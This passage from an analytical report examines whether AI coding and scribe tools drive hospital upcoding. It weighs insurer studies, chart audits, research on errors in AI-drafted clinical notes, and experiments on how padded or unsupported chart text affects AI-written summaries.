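| Anemia coding up 30% or less | Maternity stays with anemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Anemia coding up 30% or less | Maternity stays with a transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the pattern in the third and fourth rows "discordant care," meaning that coded severity rises without a matching change in treatment. They chose transfusions because doctors often use them to treat this anemia and claims record them reliably.

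The study concludes that the top tenth drove much of the overall rise in complex coding, and Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) puts it at most of the rise. That depends on how large those hospitals are. If all hospitals were the same size, the top tenth would account for only about a quarter of the rise:

(0.1 × 13.0) ÷ (0.1 × 13.0 + 0.9 × 4.2) = 26%

To account for half, they would need to treat about a quarter of all patients. That is possible, since Becker's *BCBS study* reports that anemia coding increased mainly at large health systems.

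### Whether the patients were sicker

Hospitals' main explanation, given in the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is that their patients really are sicker. The population is aging, chronic disease is more common, and simpler care has moved to outpatient settings, so hospital patients have more complicated conditions on average.

The move of simple cases to clinics could explain much of the rise at most hospitals. Suppose 51 of every 100 stays are complex, and 8 of the simple ones move to clinics. The complex share rises to 51 ÷ 92, or 55.4%, although nobody is sicker. That is about the whole rise at the slower-growing nine-tenths of hospitals. At the fastest-growing tenth, about 22 of every 100 stays, or two-fifths of the simple ones, would have had to move in under three years. The shift also doesn't explain the rise in diagnoses for births, which haven't moved to clinics,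 and an aging population is an unlikely reason for anemia codes to triple among new mothers.

The association also cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is an average of the payment weights of a hospital's stays, so more intensive coding would also raise it.

Transfusions are better evidence because a hospital can't add one to the record by rereading a blood test. In 2022, the hospitals with fast-growing anemia codes had 20 transfusions for every 100 maternity stays coded with anemia. If the added codes had been for similar patients, the transfusion rate would have risen by about 1.7 percentage points, but it rose by only 0.4. The rate still grew by half from a small base, so some of these hospitals may have treated slightly more women with severe bleeding, but far too few to explain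 the new codes.

### What a missing transfusion can't settle

Coders and hospital finance specialists object that a diagnosis of postpartum anemia should not depend on whether the patient received a transfusion. Keisha Downes, a vice president at Beth Israel Lahey Health, called transfusion "one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold" (Gale, *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*, 2026). Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association makes a similar argument in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or observation, particularly when the patient's blood count is above the transfusion threshold.

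They are right about individual patients. An insurer that rejected Nadia's diagnosis because she had no transfusion would be applying a rule that isn't in the coding guidelines. But the guidelines already allowed hospitals to report evaluated or monitored conditions, such as mild anemia, in 2022, so they don't explain why some hospitals began reporting three times as much of it.

Ericson suggests that hospitals became more alert to bleeding after the Joint Commission, which accredits them, introduced safety measures for it. That might have raised anemia coding, but the measures weren't specific to one group of hospitals, and anemia coding barely changed at the others. Ericson also treats the use of drugs that make the womb contract as a possible sign that doctors were treating anemia. Hospitals routinely give those drugs to prevent bleeding, so their use is weak evidence that a patient became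 anemic.

Two explanations remain. The hospitals may have begun to record real but mild anemia that they used to leave out, or to record anemia in women whose hemoglobin had dropped no more than usual. Transfusion rates would be the same either way. Hemoglobin results could show which explanation is right, but claims don't include them.

### Catching up or overshooting

The hospitals that grew fastest started below the others on both measures, which is consistent with under-documentation. Software vendors give the same explanation, saying that their tools correct years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The transfusion figures offer some support. In 2022, the fast-growing hospitals had 20 transfusions per 100 anemia codes, compared with 14 at the others, so they may have been recording mainly the severe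 cases.

But these hospitals didn't stop when they reached the others' level. Their rise in anemia coding divides into three parts:

8.3 points = 0.3 (growth at the other hospitals) + 3.9 (closing the gap) + 4.1 (going past them)

The rise in complex stays at the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals divides in much the same way. Of the 13.0-point rise, 4.2 points match the growth at other hospitals, 4.4 close the gap with them, and 4.4 go past it. By early 2025, the fast-growing hospitals coded anemia in births about 1.5 times as often as the others, but their transfusion rate was almost the same. Catching up doesn't easily explain this difference unless the other hospitals were still missing many cases. The split therefore helps put the rise in proportion, but it can't be used to count false codes, because nobody has shown that 8.2% is the right rate.

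The low starting point may also partly result from the researchers sorting hospitals by growth, the outcome they were studying. A hospital whose first quarter was unusually low by chance is more likely to show fast growth afterwards. The smallest hospitals in the maternity comparison had roughly 21 births a quarter, and 4% of 21 is less than one woman. At a hospital that small, one extra diagnosis could easily produce growth of more than 30%.

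Chance probably explains only a small part of the increase in complex stays, because the complex share in the top tenth rose in ten of the eleven quarters after the first. If chance were the main cause, the figures would jump mostly at the beginning and end of the study. But sorting hospitals by growth would produce a top tenth even if none had bought AI, and it also selects hospitals that changed for other reasons, such as a merger, a new specialist unit or a campaign to improve documentation.

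### One insurer's audit

The BHI study includes a chart review, which can show whether patients had the coded condition. A Blue Cross plan audited maternity cases at one hospital system, which was among the largest national outliers in complex coding growth. Between 2022 and 2024, the system's anemia codes rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. The plan reviewed cases with its own board-certified obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for postpartum anemia.

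If the audited cases were typical of the system's anemia codes, at most 4.7% of its maternity patients had a valid code (20% of 23.5%), and at least 18.8% had an invalid one. If every code in 2022 was also correct, at most 1.8 points of the 20.6-point rise were correct, or about one new code in eleven. In the earlier invented example of a coding assistant, about one in four was correct. The system may have found some women whose anemia it used to miss, but on these assumptions it would have added roughly ten false diagnoses for each of them.

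This is the most direct evidence of upcoding in either Blue Cross analysis, but it comes from a party with an interest in the answer. The study doesn't give the number of charts, how the plan selected them or which criteria it applied. Because the hospital was an outlier, its failure rate is weak evidence about other hospitals, even those in the fast-growing group, where the average anemia rate was about half as high.

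A comparison group would have helped here too. At most 4.7% of births at the audited system involved a valid case of anemia, while ordinary hospitals in the study coded anemia in about 8%. This system's patients may have bled less, or the plan's criteria may have been stricter than those most hospitals use, in which case a fair number of ordinary hospitals' codes would have failed the same audit. Reviewing thirty or forty charts from a hospital with stable coding could have shown how much of the failure rate was specific to the audited system.

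### How much of the rise was due to AI

The BHI study didn't record which hospitals used AI coding tools. It infers the tools' role from the timing of the increase, its uneven spread, and lists of press releases in which vendors and hospitals announced purchases. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* adds that the insurers reviewed hospitals with publicly disclosed AI use, and that other hospitals "followed the same patterns". One facility's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the state. The insurers chose this facility from an unstated number, so it is only an illustration. Identifying other AI users by their coding patterns assumes the link that the analysis is meant to test.

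The timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the growth than it looks. Wennberg and colleagues date significant use of AI by early adopters to 2024 and 2025. By the last quarter of 2023, the complex share in the fastest-growing tenth had already risen from 46.8% to 54.2%, or 7.4 points of an eventual 13.0-point rise. If generative AI had caused most of the growth, the pace should have picked up after that, but it went from about 1.2 points a quarter to 1.1. Some hospitals may have had AI coding tools earlier, but older software and human documentation teams could have produced the same increase.

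Adoption alone also can't explain the fast growth, because too many hospitals had adopted AI. The study cites a federal survey in which nearly 33% of hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. Only 10% can be in the top tenth for growth, so at least 23 of every 33 users were outside it. Growth may also depend on the settings, or on how hard managers press doctors to accept suggestions. The survey may also have counted generative AI that had nothing to do with coding.

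The best reason to think that AI contributed is the vendors' own advertising. Wennberg and colleagues list case studies in which SmarterDx, a company whose software searches charts before the hospital bills, claims $11.3 million a year in new net revenue at McLaren Health Care and $5.3 million at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Another vendor, Ambience, advertises a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health. Companies have reason to exaggerate such results, but these products are designed to find billable diagnoses that people missed, so they probably have some effect on coding. How much of the national rise they caused is still unknown.

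### How the insurers estimated the cost

BHI's method compares what the insurers paid with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its earlier level. Suppose a plan covers 1,000 births at Nadia's prices, and the complex share rises from 20% to 25%. The plan now pays $15,000 instead of $12,000 for 50 of those births, so the estimated extra cost is $150,000. Because both totals use the same prices, a general price increase doesn't affect the result.

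A change in patients does affect the estimate. If 20 of those 50 women really had heavy bleeding and needed longer stays, the method would still attribute the whole $150,000 to coding. It would also attribute to coding any increase that was already under way before hospitals bought AI. The study cites federal findings that hospitals billed Medicare for steadily more severe stays from 2014 to 2019.

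With this method, the researchers estimate that coding intensity caused about 20% of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or about 1.8 percentage points. They describe this as coding intensity "without a corresponding increase in care provided", but the calculation uses no data on care. Their evidence on treatment covers only one diagnosis in maternity patients. That diagnosis added an estimated $22 million, over three years according to the study but in one year according to the association's web article.

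Headlines carried much larger numbers. *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, a press release from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, attributes about $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to "more aggressive, AI-enabled coding practices nationwide". The $22 million for anemia is about 3% of the inpatient figure. The release gives no method for either estimate, and the BHI study didn't examine outpatient claims, so no published analysis supports the outpatient estimate, which is more than two-thirds of the combined $2.3 billion.

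### The $942 million estimate

In September the association published a second estimate. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse 2026, Reuters) reports that more intense inpatient coding cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is at most about $9 per member over two years. It shouldn't be added to the March estimate of $663 million, because the periods overlap and the two estimates may include much of the same money.

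The new evidence on treatment comes from patients who had major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, their diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and of excess acid in the body by 33%. The association also found more anemia diagnoses without more transfusions. Niasse's report doesn't give starting rates, so the 55% rise could be from 2% of patients to 3.1%, or from 20% to 31%.

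According to the association's release, which Bot Mutiny quotes, these secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to find. That description fits anemia and excess acid better than a blocked intestine, which doctors usually diagnose from symptoms and a scan. A coding assistant could still find the blockage in a radiology report, but then the record would contain more evidence than one lab value.

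The bowel surgery findings make it less likely that the discordance in the March study was limited to maternity care. But they have the same weakness, because mild anemia after surgery often needs no transfusion either. If the association used 2023 as a fixed baseline, as the published comparison suggests, its estimate includes any growth that would have happened without AI.

Hospitals responded that the analysis lacked context and repeated that their patients are older and more complex. The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of inconsistency, since some have upcoded their own Medicare Advantage members. Such upcoding is a reason to be wary of the insurers' motives, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular anemia code is right.

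The association's executives were more cautious in interviews than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, told CNBC that multiple factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools were "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with the help of technology more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Hashmi asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. One may have improved its documentation years before the other. To find out, the insurers could group hospitals by the date they began using a coding assistant, compare them with hospitals that hadn't yet done so, and check a random sample of the added diagnoses in both groups against laboratory results.

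## How AI-drafted notes differ from the visit and from human notes

To find out whether a note matches the visit, someone has to compare it with a recording or transcript. Research groups that did this in 2025 and 2026 reported error rates from about 1% to nearly 100%, depending on what they counted and how strictly they judged it.

### Three scribes on the same consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial scribes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations themselves, and the rest were British primary care recordings with actors as patients or American outpatient encounters. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes, proposed 13,678 errors and discarded those it rated unimportant. Two AI models from different companies then tried to refute the remaining 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. This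 left 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. This is weaker support than it looks, because the two also accepted all 13 rejected candidate errors that the researchers had mixed in, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they saw. The lead author's address is at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, but none of the scribes is the authors' own product.

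About a third of the 618 errors altered something from the consultation, 29% added something and 23% left something out. Judged by a written clinical rubric, 77% of the errors could plausibly have affected treatment or safety. That share is high partly because the review had already excluded most minor errors.

Several kinds of error matter to a payer. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash under examination findings. Other notes recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, or two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. One doctor asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as given during the visit.

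Since the 2021 reform, an invented examination no longer raises the visit level by itself, but a prescription that the doctor only considered could raise it. Errors can also cost the practice money. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient, so the plan had no stated reason.

The test was harder than some real deployments because the scribes had no patient records. For instance, when one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

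### Why the error rates disagree

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the strictness of their review affected the result. In the main review, they told the models to reject a proposed error if the note was at all defensible. For a fifth of the notes, they then had one of the models judge the same proposed errors again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

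| Review of the same 115 notes | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, harsher model alone | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Strict, gentler model alone | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Strict, both models and a tiebreak | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient, harsher model alone | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So the "one note in three" figure depends on the review standard as well as the scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's researchers who found the same effect when reviewing notes from their own product. The share of notes with a flagged error fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

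The unit also matters. In a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47%. That sounds far better than one note in three, but a note has many sentences. If errors fell independently, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 36%

Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang put typical error rates at 1% to 3% in their commentary *Beyond human ears* (2025), but they warn that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others also count omissions.

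When people judge the notes, omissions usually account for most of the errors. They made up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own 23%. Much of this gap probably comes from the method, because the strict panel accepted 24.6% of proposed inventions but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. It is easier to prove that a statement is missing from the transcript than that a fact belonged in the note. The results are closer when studies count notes with omissions instead of individual errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians who rated their own drafts reported accidental omissions in 18% of them, compared with 15.4% in the Fox study. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found omissions with all six of the primary care products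 it tested.

A note can also accurately record what was said in the visit and still be wrong about the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) used simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One AI scribe carried 11 of them into the note, and another carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in translating the patient's words, the first carried over 8 and the second all 10. The doctor would have trouble catching these because he or she heard the same wrong translation.

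### The human note as a comparison

An error rate for AI notes means little without one for the notes they replace, and Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes to compare. Palm and colleagues made that comparison in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), a vendor's study of its own scribe. Reviewers flagged invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters, and the physicians' notes scored modestly higher for quality. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate how much worse its scribe did, but since the reviewers flagged a fifth of the physicians' notes, they may have counted some reasonable inferences as invention.

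*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The AI notes scored higher overall, with 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. Their advantage came mainly from organization and thoroughness, while their accuracy score was slightly lower (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the accuracy question, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a well-organized note is accurate.

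Raters can disagree widely when using the PDQI-9, the rating scale in that study. Fox and colleagues cite a test on 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.07, so a note's score depended mostly on who rated it.

Randomized trials could make the comparison fairer, but the available ones provide little evidence about the text of the notes. Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of two AI scribes with 48,349 visits in the scribe groups. They surveyed clinicians about errors instead of auditing the notes, and the clinicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review, describes a crossover trial in which 18 emergency physicians used two products. One scored 39 on a version of the PDQI-9 and the other 36.5. That comparison can help a hospital choose between the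 two products, but it can't show whether either produces better notes than a doctor writes.

Human notes also leave out a great deal. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home care in which nurses left about half of the problems they had discussed with patients undocumented. Some of those problems were too minor to record or outside the nurse's role. A scribe that captured all of them would fill real gaps in the notes but also add clutter.

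### Whether AI notes are longer

Many doctors expect AI notes to be long, and some outpatient studies have found that notes got longer. The clearest counterexample is *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,344 encounters with 100 attending physicians in Stanford's emergency department over 13 months. The physicians chose whether to use the scribe in each encounter, and used it in 18.2% of them.

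Notes averaged 9,442 characters with the scribe and 11,087 without it. Much of that 1,645-character difference arose because physicians used the scribe more for younger and less urgent patients and for video consultations, which tend to need shorter notes. After adjustment for age, urgency, number of diagnoses, care area and the individual physician, notes written with the scribe were 690 characters shorter (95% confidence interval 273 to 1,107), or about 6% of the average note without a scribe.

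Selection may still explain some of the 690, because a physician can tell from information missing from the data that a case will be simple. The researchers ran several checks for this, but mainly on time spent documenting, their primary outcome.

The measurement may also exclude the AI's text, because a footnote describes the outcome as "physician-generated" characters. If so, the complete notes may have been longer with the scribe. The researchers interpret the result as shorter notes, and suggest that physicians relied less on templates or removed extraneous text. They didn't measure quality, so the notes may also have lost useful detail.

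If the notes really were shorter, the most likely reason the result conflicts with the outpatient studies is that the AI text replaced longer notes. The median Stanford note without a scribe had 8,874 characters, or very roughly 1,500 words, more than twice the median that Rule and colleagues found in Oregon clinics in 2018. A scribe can shorten a long note by replacing templates and imported results, but it will almost certainly produce a longer note for a doctor who normally types two sentences about a simple visit.

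Studies also use different comparisons. In another emergency department study, described in the emergency medicine review, physicians contributed more characters to the note with an AI scribe than with a human one. The notes weren't necessarily longer, because a human scribe may do more of the writing and leave the physician less to add. An AI reviewer therefore can't use length to identify AI text, and a short AI-drafted note may still be inflated.

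### How errors get past the signature

The usual safeguard against all these errors is for a clinician to read the draft before signing. Fox and colleagues point out that British regulators rely on this review in deciding that scribes that summarize consultations aren't medical devices. Their study didn't measure how many errors a signing clinician would catch, and there is little direct evidence elsewhere.

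Clinicians edit AI drafts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts from the University of California's health system with the final versions. On average, clinicians removed 3.4 sentences per section, replaced 0.8 and inserted 2.6. These counts don't show how much of the draft survived, and a heavily rewritten sentence counts as one removal and one insertion.

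Clinicians also varied widely around these averages. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that a small group, 13.5%, made far larger changes than the rest, probably by restructuring whole drafts. Clinicians typically changed the most terms in the patient's history and the fewest in the physical examination. They may have changed fewer terms there because examination sections are shorter, but Fox and colleagues found that those sections recorded examinations that never took place.

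Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at edits to words such as "likely" and "possibly". Clinicians made the wording less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. The most common substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly". This suggests that drafts sometimes sound more certain than the doctor is, and that some doctors read closely enough to notice. These edits can also affect payment, because outpatient coding rules don't allow a practice to code a diagnosis documented only as probable or suspected. But about 90% of sections had no such edit, and the study can't show how many of those needed one.

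Editing may decline as doctors get used to the software. Aslim and colleagues found that the share of AI text left unchanged rose with experience. Fox and colleagues cite a British regulator's workshop where delegates worried that clinicians check less once a product seems reliable.

A reviewer can't tell from a doctor's signature how carefully the doctor checked the AI draft, though that affects how many errors remain. In an invented example, 1,000 AI drafts each contain one examination finding, and 50 of the findings are false. Careful doctors delete 40 of the false ones, so 10 of the 960 findings they sign are wrong, or about 1%. Hurried doctors delete only 10, so 40 of the 990 findings they sign are wrong, or about 4%.

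Signatures were imperfect evidence before AI too, since doctors signed copied text and template findings they hadn't checked. But default template wording is easier to recognize because it is the same in every note, while an AI draft's mistakes are specific to the patient and often plausible. One doctor described a visit with a married couple in which the scribe recorded the husband's recent bleeding as the wife's, alongside her own bone or joint problem. The doctor said the note "all sounded reasonable".

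A doctor's signature is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it used to be. In the editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that clinicians work out what matters and test their ideas while they write. A typed assessment was therefore some evidence that the doctor had done the reasoning in it. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted assessment may have reasoned just as carefully, but the text no longer shows it. The assessment is the part of the note that payers most need to be able to trust, because visit levels now depend largely on decision making.

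Experts in Brady (2026), *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, say that clinicians remain legally responsible for errors in their notes whether or not they used AI. A clinician's signature still shows who is accountable for a statement, but it is weaker evidence that the statement is true when AI drafted the note.

### What clinicians say about billing and their notes

Two studies of online discussions give some idea of how payment affects the content of notes. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analyzed 484 comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit, including the story of the married couple. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) used 2,267 passages from similar forums.

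Contributors described notes built around billing categories. One scribe had an emergency department assessment format that followed the rules on medical decision making. Another tool reorganized the documentation into a list of problems in the decision-making section. One doctor didn't see many more patients but noticed a difference in risk adjustment coding, because the scribe added the required guideline language to the note. Another commenter advised never writing that a patient was medically ready for discharge, because an insurer might immediately deny payment.

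The most troubling example for a payer involved a child with a metabolic disease. The scribe listed every manifestation of the disease as a separate problem with its own plan, but left out the half-hour discussion that took place. More problems can support a higher visit level, so this note could have raised the bill while omitting the discussion that might have justified it.

A Canadian doctor reported saving little time with a scribe, because notes for simple visits in Canada need only a sentence or two. This is consistent with American billing creating some of the demand for long notes, though one comment isn't enough to establish that. Another contributor proposed splitting the note into AI text for "our billing overlords" and a section for doctors to write to each other.

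Comments like these can show which pressures people notice and how they think the software responds, but not how common a problem is. The contributors chose to post, and nobody verified that they were clinicians or checked their stories against patients' records. The second study also searched for product names combined with words such as "error", "wrong" and "hallucination", so it would have found many complaints even if most users were satisfied.

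The studies aren't fully independent either. All four forums in the second study also appear in the first, and the periods overlap. Both include a complaint, in nearly the same words, that productivity pay discourages proofreading, so it may well be the same comment. Atiku and Olakotan warn of "inadvertent upcoding" in their abstract, but acknowledge in the results that the comments did not directly show any.

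### Fuller, reworded or invented

An AI scribe can change a note in three ways that affect payment very differently. Suppose Ruth tells her doctor that her feet are numb most nights, perhaps a bit worse than in the spring. In the past, the doctor would have typed "neuropathy, continue current treatment".

The scribe's fuller account adds things that happened, such as the numbness at night and Ruth's comparison with the spring. If those details support a higher visit level, the old note was under-documented and the higher level may be correct.

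A reworded account describes the same events but changes their meaning or certainty. For example, Ruth's "perhaps a bit worse" becomes "progressively worsening neuropathy". Nobody invented a symptom, but the new wording supports level 4 more strongly than hers did.

An invented account describes something that didn't happen. For example, a note might record reduced sensation on testing when the doctor never touched Ruth's feet, or a new prescription that the doctor only mentioned as an option. Even if the diagnosis is right, this text can't support the claim.

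A reviewer with a transcript can usually recognize the fuller account, but rewording is much harder to judge. In the Fox study, the strict panel accepted only 4.5% of the proposed errors in which a note presented a plan as done or a possibility as definite, while the lenient reviewer accepted most of the proposed errors it reviewed in every category. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about "progressively worsening" even with the same transcript.

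A reviewer can't always tell from a transcript whether a finding was invented, because a doctor may test Ruth's feet in silence and type the true result into the draft afterwards. Some of the sentences that clinicians added to the California notes may record such findings. A reviewer who rejected everything missing from the transcript would discard observations the doctor personally made and wrote down.

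## Experiments on AI readers with padded, unsupported and persuasive text

Padded or invented text in a note costs the payer money only if it changes what the reviewer concludes. No published experiment seems to have tested whether it does so with an AI reviewer that an insurer uses. Researchers have instead tested general-purpose models on summarizing hospital charts, answering medical exam questions, grading other models' answers or deciding made-up claims.

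### Padding a hospital chart

The closest test of note inflation comes from *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), which used old records of 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research archive from a Boston hospital. For each admission, a model read all the notes from before discharge and wrote the section of the discharge summary that recounts the stay. The researchers compared this text with the version by the patient's own clinicians.

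The researchers then padded the records with extra notes, which made up 5% to 50% of the final text. Some were AI summaries of the chart up to that point, and others were passages copied from earlier notes or boilerplate with no facts about the patient. The inserts matched in length and position, so differences in the output had to come from the kind of text.

Copied passages and boilerplate barely changed the output, but AI summaries made it slightly worse for all seven reader models. The main measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, the output's ROUGE-L score against the clinicians' version was 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points lower than when the added text was copied.

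When they made up half of the record, another model rated the summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with randomly copied snippets, and 0.43 points lower than with boilerplate. These differences are about half as large as the normal variation in a single summary from run to run, so nobody would notice them in one case.

The drop might have come from the AI wording or from the content of the summaries. To find out which, Liu and colleagues had the AI reword the copied passages while keeping their facts. The table shows the change in overlap, in percentage points, for the main reader, a version of Google's Gemma 4.

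| Comparison | Inserts 10% of record | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries instead of copied text | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Reworded copies instead of copied text | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| AI summaries instead of reworded copies | −0.28 | −0.59 | −0.92 |

Rewording accounts for almost none of the drop, so the content of the AI summaries caused it. At the highest level of padding, the summaries led the reader to make about five more claims per patient than copied text did, and the share of claims that the clinicians' version supported was 3.5 percentage points lower. The share that contradicted it was only 0.6 points higher. Most of the extra claims were therefore things the clinicians hadn't mentioned, and some may have been true but unimportant.

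One plausible explanation is that an AI summary lists minor problems beside major ones, and the next model then treats them all as worth including. A clinician might find the result merely wordy, but it matters more to a payer because minor secondary diagnoses can move a hospital stay into a higher-paying group.

The model that wrote the summaries was also one of the seven readers, and its output as a reader worsened about as much as the main reader's. An insurer therefore can't assume that its AI reviewer will do better on text written by the same model, or that switching to a different model will solve the problem.

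### A diagnosis that nobody made

The second half of the study concerns diagnostic overcall, in which an AI writes a possible diagnosis into the record without support. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps asking whether a cancer has come back. The doctor writes that recurrence is unlikely, mainly to help colleagues answer the patient's question. An AI may read the note to mean that the doctors are actively considering recurrence.

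To create each overcall, the researchers picked a diagnosis that didn't appear in the patient's record. Some of these diagnoses often occur alongside the patient's main illness, and others rarely do. An AI reworded a passage from a note to make a control version, then added the diagnosis to that passage as something the doctors hadn't ruled out. The researchers counted an overcall as carried forward only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record and not in the summary of the control.

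The main reader carried forward 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The rates varied widely among the six readers that Liu and colleagues scored.

| Reader model | Accuracy rating on the original records (1–5) | Related diagnoses carried forward | Unrelated diagnoses carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 2.72 | 31.2% | 23.9% |
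| Gemma 4, 26B (main reader) | 2.66 | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.48 | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 2.35 | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.28 | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.92 | 5.8% | 2.5% |

The two most accurate readers carried forward the most overcalls, possibly because a better summarizer misses fewer details, including false ones. The instructions told every reader to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty as the notes expressed it, so a reader that found "possible" in the chart and wrote "possible" in the summary was following them.

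The main reader also carried forward longer insertions more often. A second AI wrote shorter overcalls, and the main reader carried forward only 10.2% of the related ones. The rate was 6.6% for that AI's insertions of one to six words, compared with 13.5% to 14.3% for insertions of seven to twelve words by either AI. These groups were small, but the pattern suggests that a possible diagnosis is more likely to be carried forward with a phrase of explanation than as a bare mention.

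The readers almost never turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one. But a possible diagnosis may be enough for hospital payment, because American inpatient coding rules, unlike the outpatient rules, let a hospital code a condition that the record still describes as possible or probable at discharge. Suppose that during Ruth's pneumonia admission, an AI draft adds to her chart that sepsis hasn't been ruled out, although no doctor suspected it. If the discharge summary repeats this as "possible sepsis," a coder could code it, provided the condition also needed evaluation, treatment or monitoring. A blood culture that her doctors ordered for the pneumonia could look like evaluation for sepsis.

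Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons of standard overall quality scores between summaries of the altered and control records, covering the different readers and types of overcall. Only two showed a clear difference, fewer than the roughly 3.5 expected by chance (5% of 70). A hospital or insurer that tracks only a model's average quality score could therefore miss an increase in unsupported diagnoses.

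One of the researchers, a clinician, checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. He agreed with the AI evaluator on 22, which supports the way the study counted overcalls. But he judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be genuine overcalls and considered most of the others reasonable given the record. The 24.6% and 16.1% figures therefore include some possibilities that a doctor might have raised anyway.

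Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care. The researchers deliberately chose half of the 24 pairs from cases where the evaluator had found an overcall, so this result doesn't imply that half of all genuine overcalls reach the summary.

The study has other limits. The records predate AI drafting, so all the AI text in them was synthetic. About 95% of the main AI's insertions used the condition's official code title, which isn't how clinicians usually write. The archive's rules restrict where the data can go, so the readers were models the researchers could run on their own computers. The strongest commercial models may behave differently.

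For a payer, the task given to the model matters most. Summarizing a chart rarely requires challenging a possible diagnosis. A reviewer deciding whether the evidence supports sepsis might check the blood pressure and laboratory results and reject the diagnosis. The 24.6% therefore measures how easily an unsupported diagnosis spreads through a record, and it can't be used as the share of false claims that an AI reviewer would approve.

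### Taking the repeated text out

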